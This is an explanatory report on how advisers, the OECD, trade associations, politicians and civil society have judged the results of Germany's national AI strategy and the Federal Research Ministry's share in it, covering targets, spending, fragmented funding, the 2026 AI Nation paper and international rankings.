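# Evaluations and criticisms of the German Federal Research Ministry's AI strategy results

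## Germany's AI strategy, the Research Ministry's part in it, and who has judged it

Germany's national AI strategy is the federal government's programme for researching, developing and using artificial intelligence in Germany. The cabinet adopted it on 15 November 2018, when few other countries had such a plan, and updated it in December 2020. Three ministries share responsibility for it, including the Federal Research Ministry (abbreviated BMBF until 2025 and BMFTR since). Government advisers, an international organisation, trade associations, politicians, civil society groups and journalists have all assessed its results. Much of their criticism concerns the whole government or the country, so assessing the Research Ministry's performance first requires establishing what it was responsible for.

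### The strategy and its update

The strategy has three main goals, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Review of Germany* (2024). The government wanted to secure Germany's competitiveness and make Germany and Europe leading locations for developing and applying AI. It also wanted AI to be responsible and serve the common good. Its third goal was to embed AI in society ethically, legally, culturally and institutionally, through public dialogue and active policy. Progress on this third goal is much harder to measure than competitiveness, which can at least be compared with that of other countries.

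The original plan provided €3 billion up to 2025. In June 2020 the governing coalition added €2 billion from its pandemic recovery package, bringing the total to €5 billion. In its update to the plan, the federal government earmarked the extra money mainly for supercomputers, better access to data, and research centres with closer links to regional companies, but it had not yet worked out how to divide the €2 billion (Bundesregierung, 2020). Both totals are planned budgets, not actual spending.

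The update covers five fields: people, research, transfer and application, regulation, and society. "Transfer" is the usual German policy term for moving research results into products, companies and everyday business use. A few targets are numerical. The government wanted to support 100 new AI professorships and to join its research centres and new "application hubs" into a network of at least twelve. Most of the other aims, such as more AI specialists, internationally visible research structures and more start-ups, have no figure. The government also announced that it would collect indicators, including AI use in companies, the number of AI publications and public attitudes to AI, to help it assess its own measures.

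### Which ministry does what

The OECD names the ministries for research, economic affairs and labour as jointly responsible for developing and carrying out the strategy. In practice, each has worked mostly within its usual area. The Labour Ministry set up an observatory for AI in work and society. The Economics Ministry deals with the use of AI in companies. It published a first overview of AI in German business in 2020 and funds advice centres for small and medium-sized firms.

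*Entwicklung und Anwendung von künstlicher Intelligenz in Deutschland und Europa* (2026), the AI chapter in the yearly report of the Expert Commission on Research and Innovation (EFI), describes a newer and much larger project in which 13 EU countries are developing AI models for industry. Germany is contributing €1 billion. The Economics Ministry has coordinated the project since November 2025, so the results will reveal little about the Research Ministry's work.

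The Research Ministry funds much of the strategy's scientific side, including the AI competence centres. In 2020 there were six: five at universities (Berlin, Dresden/Leipzig, Dortmund/Sankt Augustin, Munich and Tübingen) and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. The government promised the university centres permanent funding, shared with the federal states (Länder), if they did well in a scientific evaluation. EFI also counts the ministry's competence centres among the programmes meant to help medium-sized firms adopt AI, so the ministry is partly responsible for transfer.

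The ministry gave figures for its talent programmes in a December 2025 reply to parliament, written on the government's behalf (Bundesregierung, 2025). It funds professorships that the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation awards to leading AI researchers from abroad. Universities filled 20 of these posts between 2020 and 2024, at a cost of about €45 million up to 2025 and a planned €40 million more up to 2031. The posts are one of several routes to the 100 new professorships. Three federally funded graduate schools, the Zuse Schools, have supported 420 master's and doctoral students on a budget of about €25 million for 2021 to 2027. A smaller programme that introduces young researchers abroad to German institutes has supported 537 people, at least 23 of whom later took a longer-term post in Germany.

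That count of 23 records something that happened after the funding, while most of the other figures show money paid out and places filled. The government also told parliament that it had no data on AI experts who trained in Germany and then moved abroad, so nobody can use its figures to compare arrivals with departures.

Research projects are harder to define. The ministry and the Länder jointly finance the Max Planck, Fraunhofer, Helmholtz and Leibniz organisations, but these are legally independent, and the Länder are responsible for universities. When the Greens asked about AI in science, the ministry replied that it could not clearly separate projects that use AI from those that do not, and so could not supply the requested figures for all of them.

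Several bodies also pay for computing. The 2020 update committed the federal government and the Länder to expanding the Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, the alliance of Germany's largest academic computing centres. Jülich and Stuttgart also each host a European "AI factory", a supercomputer with support services for scientists, start-ups and smaller companies. EFI estimates that the Jülich machine has the computing capacity of roughly 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

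In May 2025 a new government reorganised the ministries. The old Ministry of Education and Research gave up much of its education work and became the Ministry of Research, Technology and Space. Its minister, Dorothee Bär, promised to bring all technology and innovation policy together "in einer Hand" (in one hand). The Greens quoted that phrase back at her in the question that prompted the Bundesregierung's *100-Tage-Bilanz von Bundesministerin Dorothee Bär* (2025). But the same government created a separate Ministry for Digital Affairs and State Modernisation, which drafted the German rules for enforcing the EU's AI Act.

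More government bodies now handle AI policy than in 2018. The Research Ministry (BMFTR) houses the staff unit for the Hightech Agenda, the government's 2025 programme for key technologies, according to the imprint of the ministry's *Roadmap Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). But it was the digital minister who presented the AI Nation 2030 paper, a set of goals agreed between ministries, in November 2026. The AI Action Plan of 2023, the Research Ministry's update to its own part of the strategy, predates this division of responsibilities.

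### How the judges work

EFI is the evaluator closest to the government. The cabinet decided to set it up in August 2006, and its six members serve for four years, according to an answer to parliament by the Bundesregierung (2019). The cabinet also chooses the members, and IfM Bonn's *Appointment of Professor Welter to EFI* (2022) records one such decision. EFI's task is to compare the German research and innovation system with those of other countries and with its own past, and to recommend changes. The ministry told parliament in 2019 that it did not evaluate its advisory bodies by any uniform method because they should work free of control. The ministry need not follow their recommendations, but it takes note of each one and decides case by case what to do with it.

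This closeness has not stopped EFI from criticising Germany's progress on AI. In February 2024 the commission gave Chancellor Olaf Scholz a report which found that Germany and the EU were falling behind in AI development, and the press release, Stifterverband's *Schlüsseltechnologie künstliche Intelligenz* (2024), called for a race to catch up. A likelier source of bias is that EFI campaigns for policies and later assesses them. EFI (2025) welcomed the new Digital Ministry as a big step and partly credited the persistence of its own departing chairman, Uwe Cantner. The circle of experts is also fairly small. Cantner's successor, Irene Bertschek, heads a department at ZEW, an economics institute in Mannheim that led the research consortium behind the government's 2020 study of AI use in business.

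For its 2026 chapter, EFI commissioned an outside study of AI publications, patents and companies, and a representative survey of firms on generative AI. It also used data from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, and from the research organisation Epoch AI. This material is solid for describing where Germany stands but much weaker for judging a ministry, because a country's patents and companies also depend on tax law, capital markets, electricity prices and many other factors outside a research minister's control.

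The three lead ministries asked the OECD to support their 2023–2024 evaluation of the strategy with an international benchmarking, which compares Germany with other countries on common indicators. Between November 2022 and February 2023, the OECD gathered data on the strategy's five fields and on the world of work, and then presented preliminary results and recommendations to the ministries. From July to October 2023, it looked more closely at transfer, the public sector, healthcare and environmental sustainability, drawing on more than 90 interviewees and four site visits.

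Part of the data came from an OECD programme on AI and work that, according to the OECD's abstract, the German federal government finances. The Labour Ministry provided this support, not the Research Ministry. Still, the ministries under review had invited the OECD to review them, helped to fund some of its data and heard its first conclusions before the interviews began. This is a reason to read the praise with some care, but hardly a reason to discount the criticism, which the OECD had no obvious motive to exaggerate. The review's age is a more practical problem, because the interviews ended in October 2023 and business use of AI has changed a great deal since.

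Trade associations bring practical knowledge and a stake in the outcome. In its comment on the Hightech Agenda, *Wegweiser für die Hightech-Republik* (2025), the digital industry association Bitkom asks for less bureaucracy, faster applications and a long-term funding strategy coordinated across ministries. It also blames overcomplex responsibilities for holding back transfer. Companies that have applied for funding know where the delays are, but they may also receive the grants, so their association has good reason to argue that funding should be larger and easier to get. Associations are also partly inside the system they criticise. The Bundesregierung told parliament that the ministry regularly appoints association representatives to its advisory bodies, and EFI uses Bitkom's survey data in its own chapter.

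Politicians examine the strategy mainly through written questions, which the ministry answers on the government's behalf. The answers often contain figures that appear nowhere else. The parties' commentary is less reliable, because parties move between government and opposition. The Greens, for example, pressed the ministry in 2025 on computing power and scattered funding, but they had been in government until that May and had run the Economics Ministry.

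### One report, two readings

The OECD's assessment was favourable overall but included many reservations. It found Germany "well-positioned overall to keep pace" in global competition, mainly because of its research, but said the country would need reforms to meet its ambitions, including coordination from the Chancellery, wider access to data and more capital for growing start-ups.

Germany Trade & Invest, the federal agency that promotes the country to foreign investors, simplified the OECD's assessment in its press release *OECD Deems Germany “Global Leader” in Artificial Intelligence*. The headline leaves out limits that appear in the passages the agency quoted. In one, the OECD credited the strategy with laying the foundation for Germany to become a global leader in AI *research*. In the other, it called Germany "poised to be a global leader in AI and environmental sustainability",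 which is a forecast about one field.

The release also played down the weaknesses the OECD had found. The OECD had described slow adoption in industry, with manufacturing behind other sectors, as well as scarce venture capital, closed government datasets, patchy digital infrastructure and ministries that risked duplicating each other's work. In the release, Germany Trade & Invest wrote of "room for further development and growth" and told foreign companies that the German market had plenty of space for them. The agency belonged to the Economics Ministry, so the Research Ministry did not write the headline. An agency whose job is to attract investors can be expected to choose the most favourable findings. The episode mainly shows the risk of relying on anyone's summary of the OECD's view.

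The response to EFI's 2026 report was similar. In *EFI-Gutachten 2026* (2026), the parliamentary group of the SPD (SPD-Fraktion), one of the governing parties, announced that the commission had confirmed the government's course, while acknowledging the call for more use of AI and more transfer. In the report's AI chapter, EFI rated Germany and the EU as capable in research, middling in patents and comparatively poor at developing innovative products.

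### Four recurring criticisms

Critics repeatedly make four complaints. They say the government's targets are too vague for anyone to tell whether it has met them. They also say funding is spread over so many programmes and authorities that nobody steers the whole. When the Greens asked in 2025 what the government would do about this in AI research, it merely referred them to its introductory remarks. Many critics also find the transfer of research into practice weak, and the government itself provided early evidence of this in its 2020 update, which cited a study in which only about six percent of the surveyed companies used AI. The broadest complaint is that Germany lags behind the United States and China.

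## What the strategy papers and budget figures show about targets and funding

The complaints about vague targets and scattered funding are the easiest to check against the government's own documents. A target can be checked if it has a number, a date and an agreed way of measuring it. Funding is harder to trace because the published totals count different things, and most cover the whole government without showing the Research Ministry's share.

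### From 100 professors to a tenth of the economy

The promise of 100 additional AI professorships nearly meets all three conditions. It has a number, and the strategy's budget ran to 2025, which gives a natural date for judging it. Anyone can count appointments once the ministries say which posts qualify. The Research Ministry's Humboldt professorships account for 20. It is harder to show that the posts are additional, because the count would also rise if a university renamed a vacant computer science chair or hired someone it would have hired anyway.

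The Hightech Agenda has the far bigger goal of making ten percent of Germany's economic output "AI-based" by 2030. The government's technology roadmap for this goal, Hightech Agenda Deutschland's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), sets eight milestones, none of which measures the AI-based share of output.

Whether Germany meets the goal of ten percent of its output, or more than €400 billion a year, depends on what counts as AI output. If the entire output of every company that uses AI counts, Germany has probably reached the goal already, since EFI reports that more than half of large German companies used AI in 2025. If only sales of AI products count, the goal is probably out of reach. Counting the extra value that AI adds to production makes the most economic sense, but it would require estimating what companies would have produced without AI.

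The rest of the roadmap is more concrete than its headline goal. All 25 milestones have a year attached, and seven have a numerical target, such as 100 worked examples of transfer by 2028. A few others are events that anyone can verify, such as the start of new supercomputers in Munich and Stuttgart in 2027. Most of the remaining milestones have a measure but no target amount. For instance, the government wants "substantially" more AI products from Germany by 2030 and proposes to count the "competitive" ones.

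The government wants four times as many AI start-ups in 2030 as in 2025 and puts the target at 4,000, which implies a starting point of about 1,000. Using the company database Crunchbase, EFI counted 1,980 AI companies in Germany in February 2025, of which 31.3 percent, or about 620, were less than five years old. If those are the start-ups, their number would have to grow more than sixfold to reach 4,000. Either starting figure may be reasonable for its own definition of a start-up, but the government will need to use one definition consistently.

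Another milestone is for more than half of small and medium-sized manufacturers to use AI in their core processes by 2029. Its indicator is the share of these firms that use AI, which would include a manufacturer whose office staff draft emails with a chatbot, even though that is not a core process. Germany is also supposed to become one of the world's leading data centre locations. Progress is measured by whether it at least doubles its overall computing capacity and quadruples its capacity for AI and high-performance computing, but it could do both and still fall behind countries that build faster.

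Some dates also depend on decisions that no German ministry controls. Under the roadmap, a European "AI gigafactory", a computing centre with power equivalent to about 100,000 H100 chips, is due to start operating in Germany in 2028. The European Commission plans only five of these centres, and 76 consortia had expressed interest by mid-2025. EFI adds that a new data centre in Germany can wait up to seven years for its grid connection.

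The roadmap also spreads responsibility widely. For the milestone on AI products, it names five federal ministries and the Länder. For the health milestones, by contrast, the Health Ministry is the only ministry named. One of these is that 70 percent of health and care facilities should use AI to help with their documentation by 2028, and parliament will know which minister to ask if that target is missed. A footnote makes every federal measure in the roadmap subject to available budget funds, so even precise targets depend on funding.

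In November 2019 the government published an interim report on the strategy's first year, according to the OECD. The indicators announced in the 2020 update, such as AI use in companies, cover the whole country, so they could all improve even if a particular programme achieved nothing.

### How much of the €5 billion did the government spend?

In August 2023, the German AI Association, which represents about 400 AI companies, complained that the government had spent only €1.28 billion of the strategy's €5 billion by May of that year (KI Bundesverband, 2023). Ministry data from January 2024 show a higher share, with €1.97 billion out of €3.01 billion in additional project funds. EFI later reported that the government had used €2.8 billion of about €5 billion for concrete projects by the end of 2024.

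| Source | Cut-off date | Amount | Measured against | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KI Bundesverband | May 2023 | €1.28 billion, money spent | €5 billion, whole planned budget | 26% |
| Ministry data | January 2024 | €1.97 billion, additional project funds | €3.01 billion, additional project funds only | 65% |
| EFI | End of 2024 | €2.8 billion, used for concrete projects | About €5 billion, whole planned budget | 56% |

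The share of funding spent appears to fall in the last column because the ministry data measure spending against a smaller total than the full €5 billion. Measured against €5 billion, the ministry's figure of €1.97 billion is 39 percent, and the shares rise from 26 to 39 to 56 percent.

The amounts may not be fully comparable either. The total grew by €690 million between May 2023 and January 2024, or about €86 million a month, compared with an average of €24 million a month over the previous four and a half years. Spending may have accelerated, since research programmes start slowly and pay out grants in instalments. But the later figure may also include grants that ministries had approved but not yet paid. EFI's phrase "used for concrete projects" is also ambiguous, and may exclude permanent funding for institutions such as the AI competence centres.

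The basic criticism of the government holds despite these uncertainties. Had it spread the €5 billion evenly over 2019 to 2025, it would have spent about €4.3 billion by the end of 2024. EFI's figure is €1.5 billion lower. Some delay was inevitable because the last €2 billion was added only in 2020. Even so, 44 percent of the announced money was still unspent with one year left.

Slow administration is one possible cause of the shortfall. Another is that the full amount was never budgeted, since a multi-year total is a political announcement and parliament votes on the actual budget each year. KI Bundesverband noted that the draft federal budget for 2024 clearly cut AI spending across the ministries. If ministries could not spend the money they had, announcing a larger total will achieve little until they process applications faster, but faster processing will not help if the finance minister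 withheld the money.

All three totals cover the whole government. For the Research Ministry alone, the best-known figure is the "AI budget" of more than €1.6 billion for the parliamentary term that began in 2021. This was a planned sum, so subtracting it from the three totals would not show what the other ministries spent.

### Many programmes, many owners

In its 2026 report, EFI describes public AI funding as fragmented across many European, national and state programmes. The EU funds AI research through its research framework programme, where the number of projects and the amount of funding have both risen markedly. It also supports AI applications through the Digital Europe Programme, and the European Investment Bank runs the TechEU programme. Germany has its national strategy and the Hightech Agenda, and the German states have their own programmes.

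In robotics, for example, the roadmap includes a planned federal "robotics booster" to take AI-based robots from the laboratory to the market. The government says that the new programme complements existing centres or laboratories in Baden-Württemberg, North Rhine-Westphalia, Bavaria, Bremen, Saxony and Thuringia. However, a small company looking for a partner or a grant may see seven places to apply.

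In August 2023, KI Bundesverband warned against spreading funds across many measures that each ministry runs separately, by the "watering-can principle", a German expression for giving everyone a little. The association wanted the ministries to pool their money for a few flagship projects with international appeal and, above all, for computing infrastructure.

Variety can be useful, because regional centres know their local companies and a government that backs several research approaches is less exposed if one fails. The case for concentration is strongest where size matters, as in training large AI models, because ten small computing clusters cannot replace one large one. Neither EFI nor the association measured how often two programmes funded the same thing. Their evidence shows that the system is complicated and that duplication is likely, but not how much the duplication costs.

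The association also had an interest in a shift from many small grants to a few large infrastructure projects, because it had promoted its own plan for a dedicated AI computing centre, called LEAM, and had written a feasibility study for it on behalf of the Economics Ministry. EFI, which has no such project to promote, also wants funding structures harmonised between policy fields and between levels of government, though it sees this mainly as a European task.

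### The AI Action Plan

The Research Ministry was the first to respond, presenting the main points of its AI Action Plan on 23 August 2023 and the full document on 7 November. BMBF's *Aktionsplan Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023) portrays the ministry as a long-standing driver of German AI research and argues that Germany needs to be able to develop AI systems according to its own ideas.

In its first response, KI Bundesverband supported the ministry's aims of expanding AI infrastructure, improving access to data and making it easier to start companies based on research. It also welcomed the ministry's intention to invest more in AI when money for digital policy was scarce, and the plan for start-ups and smaller firms to get access to computing power. But it wrote that Germany's problem was less a lack of good strategy papers than a lack of implementation.

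KI Bundesverband (2023) was more critical in its second statement, in November. It still praised the plan as an important commitment and a clearly structured, comprehensive survey of opportunities and challenges, but found that many of the ministry's promised contributions lacked concrete measures or reliable figures by which to judge them. The only budget information was a brief table of the ministry's total AI spending for 2017 to 2024. The association had expected a detailed breakdown in the weeks since August, and without one it suspected that the €1.6 billion included projects whose main purpose was not AI.

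The ministry later admitted to parliament that it could not clearly separate AI projects from others. This makes the suspicion somewhat more plausible, because the same difficulty makes an "AI budget" hard to audit. Outsiders therefore cannot rule out that the ministry inflated the figure, though the admission does not prove that it did. Year-to-year changes in the AI budget may also partly reflect changes in labelling.

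The association was also disappointed by the plan's provisions for computing. The plan covered only the expansion of existing supercomputing centres, included no additional large data centres for AI, and did not explain how companies would get computing time more easily. The 2026 roadmap goes further in its plans, which include the gigafactory and opening the new academic supercomputers to commercial use.

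The association treated the Research Ministry more as an ally in improving coordination than as the cause of the problem. The ministry's plan acknowledged that the other ministries would have to contribute. The association called the lack of a joint response a central failure of federal AI policy and urged the Research Ministry to push for one. The national strategy still dated from the previous government, and the ministry could not rewrite it alone.

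### The Hightech Agenda and the task force

The next government responded with the Hightech Agenda of 2025, which includes about €1.5 billion for AI by EFI's count. That is less than the €2.2 billion of the old strategy's €5 billion budget that had not gone into concrete projects by the end of 2024. Adding the two budgets to get €6.5 billion for AI would be misleading, because much of the original €5 billion may never have been spent.

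Industry had asked for more than that. *Deutschland zum KI-Hotspot machen* (May 2025), by the digital association Bitkom, made ten recommendations. The first was to increase funding for the national AI strategy and add a strategy for applying AI, and the third was to combine and strengthen the funding programmes.

In the summer of 2026, the Chancellery decided to set up an AI task force as a joint response. According to *Bundesregierung gründet KI-Taskforce* (2026), its first job was a comprehensive inventory of the government's current AI measures. This is strong evidence for the charge of fragmentation, because the government needed a special body to list its own measures more than seven years after adopting a national strategy.

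The task force began work on 2 July under Markus Richter, a state secretary in the Digital Ministry. This arrangement partly matched the OECD's recommendation of coordination from the Chancellery, because the Chancellery ordered the work but a ministry with no formal authority over the others ran it.

### The AI Nation 2030 paper

Four months later, digital minister Karsten Wildberger presented the resulting paper, AI Nation 2030, at the government's Digital Summit in Berlin on 2 and 3 November 2026. It contains 18 key measures and measurable goals, according to Hesse (2026) in *Deutschland will zur KI-Nation werden*. They cover the use of AI in companies and public authorities, computing infrastructure, access to the most advanced models, skilled workers, and safe use. According to *Bundesregierung legt neuen KI-Fahrplan vor* (2026), the government wants Germany to become a "sovereign AI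 nation" and narrow the gap with the United States and China, and it considers the next 12 to 18 months especially important.

The follow-up arrangements are better than before. State secretaries from the ministries are to meet at least once a quarter, and a monitoring process should check progress and allow corrections. Menzel (2026), in *Kein Bericht, ein Arbeitsauftrag* ("not a report, a work assignment"), described the paper as the task force's first joint roadmap, focused mainly on wider use of AI.

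The Centre for Digital Rights and Democracy (Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie), a donation-funded civil society group, came close to the opposite conclusion. In *Mehr Bericht als echte Strategie* (2026) ("more report than real strategy"), it objected that the strategy paper mostly relabels existing plans, such as European industrial funding, data spaces, the data centre strategy, gigafactories and easier immigration for skilled workers. It argued that the new projects lack financial or regulatory substance, "at least for now".

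The charge of relabelling is well supported. Industrial AI funding, shared data and the gigafactory all appear in the Hightech Agenda's roadmap of May 2026, half a year before the summit. But the task force was asked to gather existing measures in one place, and critics had been asking for this for years. A joint list can reduce duplication even if it contains no new ideas. The lack of money is the more serious objection, because the government itself describes a race in which the United States and China are investing more in computing than the EU's entire annual budget.

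The Centre did credit the paper with some new elements. The ministries now agree on four approaches to advanced AI models: secure access to the world's best models, European models as a fallback, specialised models for industry, and research into alternative kinds of AI and chips. They have also jointly endorsed expanding a German AI safety institute, which the government had already announced. The Centre expects future budgets to show whether the European parts of this plan are serious or merely make continued dependence on American suppliers more comfortable.

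Only ministries sat on the task force, and the Centre found little about society among the paper's measures, although society is officially part of the framework. The Centre was more puzzled that the paper barely mentions EU laws such as the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act, which give governments considerable power over how companies use AI. The target year also falls after the current parliamentary term, so today's ministers may not be in office to answer for the result.

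Other reactions dealt mainly with the summit. Menhard (2026), in *Ein Digitalminister auf Mission*, quoted Jutta Horstmann of the Open Source Business Alliance, an industry association, who welcomed central political steering of AI but found the discussion largely lacking in substance. Kai Dittmann of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil liberties group, said there had been too little room for questions about privacy and access to public services. A press commentary in Mittelstand Cafe's *Nach dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026) warned against investing without clear goals or a long-term strategy. It argued that Wildberger should choose fields where Germany could compete, and suggested computing capacity for medium-sized firms and AI combined with machinery and robotics.

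This last request is central, because it is easier to list 18 measures that every ministry can agree on than to decide which programmes to end.

### What nobody has measured

Better monitoring would show whether Germany reaches its targets, but not whether public money was the reason. EFI found in 2026 that there were still no robust evaluations of the AI funding's causal effect. Neither the government nor its critics can therefore demonstrate whether the €2.8 billion worked.

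A causal evaluation needs an estimate of what would have happened without the programme. Comparing companies before and after a grant is not enough, because AI use in German companies more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, with or without grants. Researchers therefore need a comparison group. In the simplest version, called difference-in-differences, they calculate:

*effect = (change among funded companies) − (change among similar unfunded companies)*

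If the share of funded companies selling an AI product rises from 10 to 30 percent, while the share among similar unfunded companies rises from 10 to 24 percent, the programme's estimated effect is 6 percentage points, not 20. The method works only if the share would have risen equally in both groups without the grants. This is a strong assumption because ambitious companies are more likely to apply.

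Rejected applicants offer a better comparison. If reviewers score the proposals and the ministry funds all those above a cutoff, the projects just below it should closely resemble those just above it. Where many proposals are equally good, the ministry could draw lots. Either way, it would have to keep records of both funded and rejected applicants and track them for several years through data on patents, sales, jobs or publications. It would also need a consistent definition of an AI project.

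Some parts of the strategy will be hard to evaluate this way. There are only six AI competence centres, each with its own history, and no obvious set of rejected centres to compare them with. For publicly financed computing centres, EFI recommends the more modest step of continuously monitoring how heavily they are used and for what. Grants to companies and individual researchers are much easier to evaluate if the ministries collect the data from the start. The government says in the Hightech Agenda's roadmap that it still has to work out how to measure impact, and many of the programmes listed there have yet to begin.

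## What international comparisons show about Germany's position

Critics of German AI policy often turn to international rankings because a government can meet its own targets and still fall behind other countries. EFI has documented a lag for years. In 2022 it found Germany and Europe behind the leading countries in many key technologies, most clearly in digital ones, and in 2024 it placed both outside the world's top group in AI. *Wege zur Stärkung der Forschung und Anwendung von künstlicher Intelligenz in Europa* (Weber, Dachs and colleagues, 2026) reviews those findings and provides the publication, patent and company counts for EFI's 2026 report.

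EFI commissioned the study but had no influence on its text. One of the two institutes that carried it out belongs to Fraunhofer, which the Research Ministry helps to finance. Germany does best in research, but that result comes from counting papers in a database, which leaves little room for favouritism. The figures cover whole countries rather than the ministry's own work.

### Fifth in papers and fifth in patents

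Researchers in Germany published 14,415 AI papers in 2024. Using the Scopus database of scientific literature, EFI ranks Germany fifth in the world, behind China, the United States, India and the United Kingdom, and first in the EU. The EU as a whole published clearly more than the United States, so any claim that Europe trails the United States in AI research must rest on a measure other than the number of papers.

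Weber and colleagues compare countries by their AI publications. China has led for years in total AI publications, but the United States clearly leads in natural language processing, the branch of AI behind chatbots, in both the number and the relevance of papers. German researchers have at least joined the shift to generative AI, which accounted for 13.4 percent of German AI papers in 2024. That was the third-highest share among the ten countries that publish most, after the United States (16.9 percent) and Italy (15.3 percent). In China the share was 8.7 percent. Publications are the EFI indicator closest to the Research Ministry's own responsibilities.

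EFI counts "transnational" patent applications, meaning inventions filed at the European Patent Office or through the World Intellectual Property Organization's international procedure. This leaves out inventions that companies protect only at home. German applicants filed 1,709 between 2020 and 2022, which again put the country fifth, behind the United States, China, Japan and South Korea, and first in the EU.

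Most of these applications came from large companies such as Siemens, Bosch, Volkswagen and Bayer. For most of the big applicants, AI makes up less than a tenth of their transnational patent applications. Siemens Healthcare is the exception, with about a quarter. German industry seems to use AI mainly to improve the cars, machines and medical equipment it already makes. The patent count stops in 2022, before ministries had spent most of the strategy's money.

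### Nine notable models

EFI measures innovation closer to the market by counting notable AI models. Organisations in the EU released 24 between 2023 and 2025, including eleven from France and nine from Germany. The United States leads by a wide margin, followed by China, which is well ahead of the United Kingdom and the EU.

EFI bases its verdict of strong research, middling patents and weak new products on these counts of papers, patents and models. The evidence is weakest for products. Epoch AI decides which models count as notable, and its list has only nine German entries, so adding or omitting one changes the total by 11 percent. A notable model is also not necessarily a product. Research institutions built most of the German ones, often with American partners, as the Technical University of Berlin did with Google. The only German companies on the list are DeepL, deepset and Bosch.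 A manufacturer that builds excellent AI into a milling machine would probably not appear. The nine models alone could not support EFI's verdict, but it is probably still right because the spending and investment figures point the same way.

AI companies are also getting harder to assign to a single country. In a May 2026 speech (Bundesregierung, *Zur Zwischenbilanz des BMDS nach einem Jahr*, 2026), digital minister Wildberger said that Germany builds AI and does not merely use it. His example was the German company Aleph Alpha, which is joining forces with Cohere, Canada's leading AI company.

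Most of Europe's publicly funded models are far smaller than the leading commercial models, which have more than 500 billion parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training. Teuken-7B, from a project run by two Fraunhofer institutes, has seven billion. The French company Mistral, which has also received public support, released a model comparable in size to the leading ones in December 2025, with up to 675 billion parameters.

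EFI also describes one way research fails to become a product. Legal worries about the EU's General Data Protection Regulation delayed the release of some German research models by several months, and the researchers then released them under licences that ruled out commercial use. The Research Ministry had no power to change the regulation.

### AI companies, in total and per head

EFI's Crunchbase count of 1,980 AI companies puts Germany first in the EU and seventh in the world. The same database listed 21,719 in the United States, about eleven times as many. But the United States also has about four times as many people, so a fairer comparison divides each count by the population:

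*companies per million people = number of companies ÷ population in millions*

The result is 24 for Germany, with about 83.5 million people, and 64 for the United States, with about 341 million. Adjusting for population reduces the American lead from eleven to one to about 2.7 to one.

| Country | AI companies, February 2025 | Population in millions (approximate) | AI companies per million people |
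|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 21,719 | 341 | 64 |
| United Kingdom | 3,985 | 69 | 58 |
| Canada | 2,318 | 41.5 | 56 |
| Netherlands | 759 | 18 | 42 |
| Germany | 1,980 | 83.5 | 24 |
| France | 1,441 | 68.5 | 21 |
| Japan | 2,302 | 124 | 19 |
| China | 4,500 | 1,408 | 3 |
| India | 4,286 | 1,450 | 3 |

Germany would need about 5,300 AI companies to match the American density, 3,300 more than it has. The comparison with the Netherlands is more awkward for German policymakers, because the Netherlands has nearly twice as many AI companies per head as Germany, even though companies there work under the same EU data protection law and in the same fragmented European market.

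Crunchbase is an American commercial database and may miss companies that never look for foreign investors. China's figure of three companies per million people may reflect incomplete coverage as much as a real shortage. A consultancy with five employees also counts as much as OpenAI.

### Computing capacity

The gap is widest in computing. EFI found about 26,000 H100 equivalents in Germany's publicly documented large data centres in 2025. The United States has roughly six times China's documented capacity, and European countries have orders of magnitude less than either. The Jülich supercomputer alone is nearly as large as the German total. In the United States, by contrast, private companies build, finance and use most of the capacity.

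German companies are planning their own AI data centres. Deutsche Telekom has announced one with an estimated 20,000 H100 equivalents, and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the retail group that owns Lidl, is planning one with up to 100,000 AI chips. If both open as planned, most of Germany's AI computing capacity could soon be privately owned.

All these comparisons are rough. Epoch AI's data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's large data centres, and EFI warns readers to treat the numbers as relative sizes, not as an inventory. Coverage also differs between public and private centres, so multiplying the German figure by five or ten would not give a reliable total. Academic centres usually publish their machines' specifications, while companies often keep theirs secret. Germany's mostly public capacity may therefore be better documented than America's, in which case the true gap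 between the two countries is even larger.

Another estimate comes from the economist Monika Schnitzer, who told FAZ (2026) that Europe has 5 percent of the world's computing capacity but 20 percent of its economic output.

### Spending and venture capital

Spending on AI by governments and companies together shows more precisely where Germany falls short. EFI uses OECD estimates for 2023, which put German spending at €22.1 billion, with 49 percent of it going to research and development. The rest went on data and equipment. Splitting each total accordingly gives these shares of economic output:

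| AI spending in 2023, percent of GDP | Research and development | Data and equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| EU | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| United States | 0.35 | 0.87 | 1.22 |

Relative to the size of its economy, Germany spends more on AI research than the EU average and about three quarters as much as the United States. It spends less than a third of the American share on data and equipment, and about half the EU average. These figures support EFI's verdict better than the nine notable models do, and most of the weakness they show is outside the Research Ministry's traditional field. EFI adds that the gap with the United States widened in 2025.

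EFI's venture capital figures cover the EU as a whole, not Germany alone. EU investors put $13.1 billion into AI in 2025, compared with $119.8 billion from American investors, $19.4 billion from British ones and $16.3 billion from Chinese ones. AI companies in the EU received $13.8 billion, nearly a third of it from the United States, while American companies received $135.8 billion. The figures include only flows between the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Canada, so money from Japan or the Gulf states is missing.

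EFI's possible explanations are Europe's fragmented capital market, strict investment rules for insurers, household saving habits, and pension systems that rely more on current contributions than on invested funds.

Even a perfectly accurate ranking could not show what the AI strategy changed. Germany ranks fifth in publications, but without causal evaluations nobody can tell whether the funding achieved nothing or kept the country from ranking lower.

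### From leading location to "number three"

In 2018 the government aimed to make Germany and Europe leading AI locations. When the cabinet held a retreat at Neuhardenberg Castle in August 2026, *Bundesregierung will bei KI aufholen* (2026), a news report of 25 August, described a more modest aim of catching up considerably and becoming number three. The report commented that the government had apparently given up on a real top position.

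The Federal Government's official account, *Strengthening competitiveness and innovation* (2026), is more upbeat and does not mention third place. In it, the government asks how Germany can "continue to rank among the world's best" in the age of AI, but later says it wants the country to "return to the forefront" technologically. These phrases are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Germany is already among the leaders and the second that it has fallen behind.

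Becoming number three is a clearer goal than becoming a leading location because it specifies a rank. Its difficulty depends on whether the goal is for Germany or Europe, and on what is measured. Germany alone ranks fifth in papers and patents and seventh in companies. It would have to more than double its number of companies to overtake India and come third. The EU already ranks second in papers and companies and third in patents, and the United Kingdom remains its close rival only in notable models.

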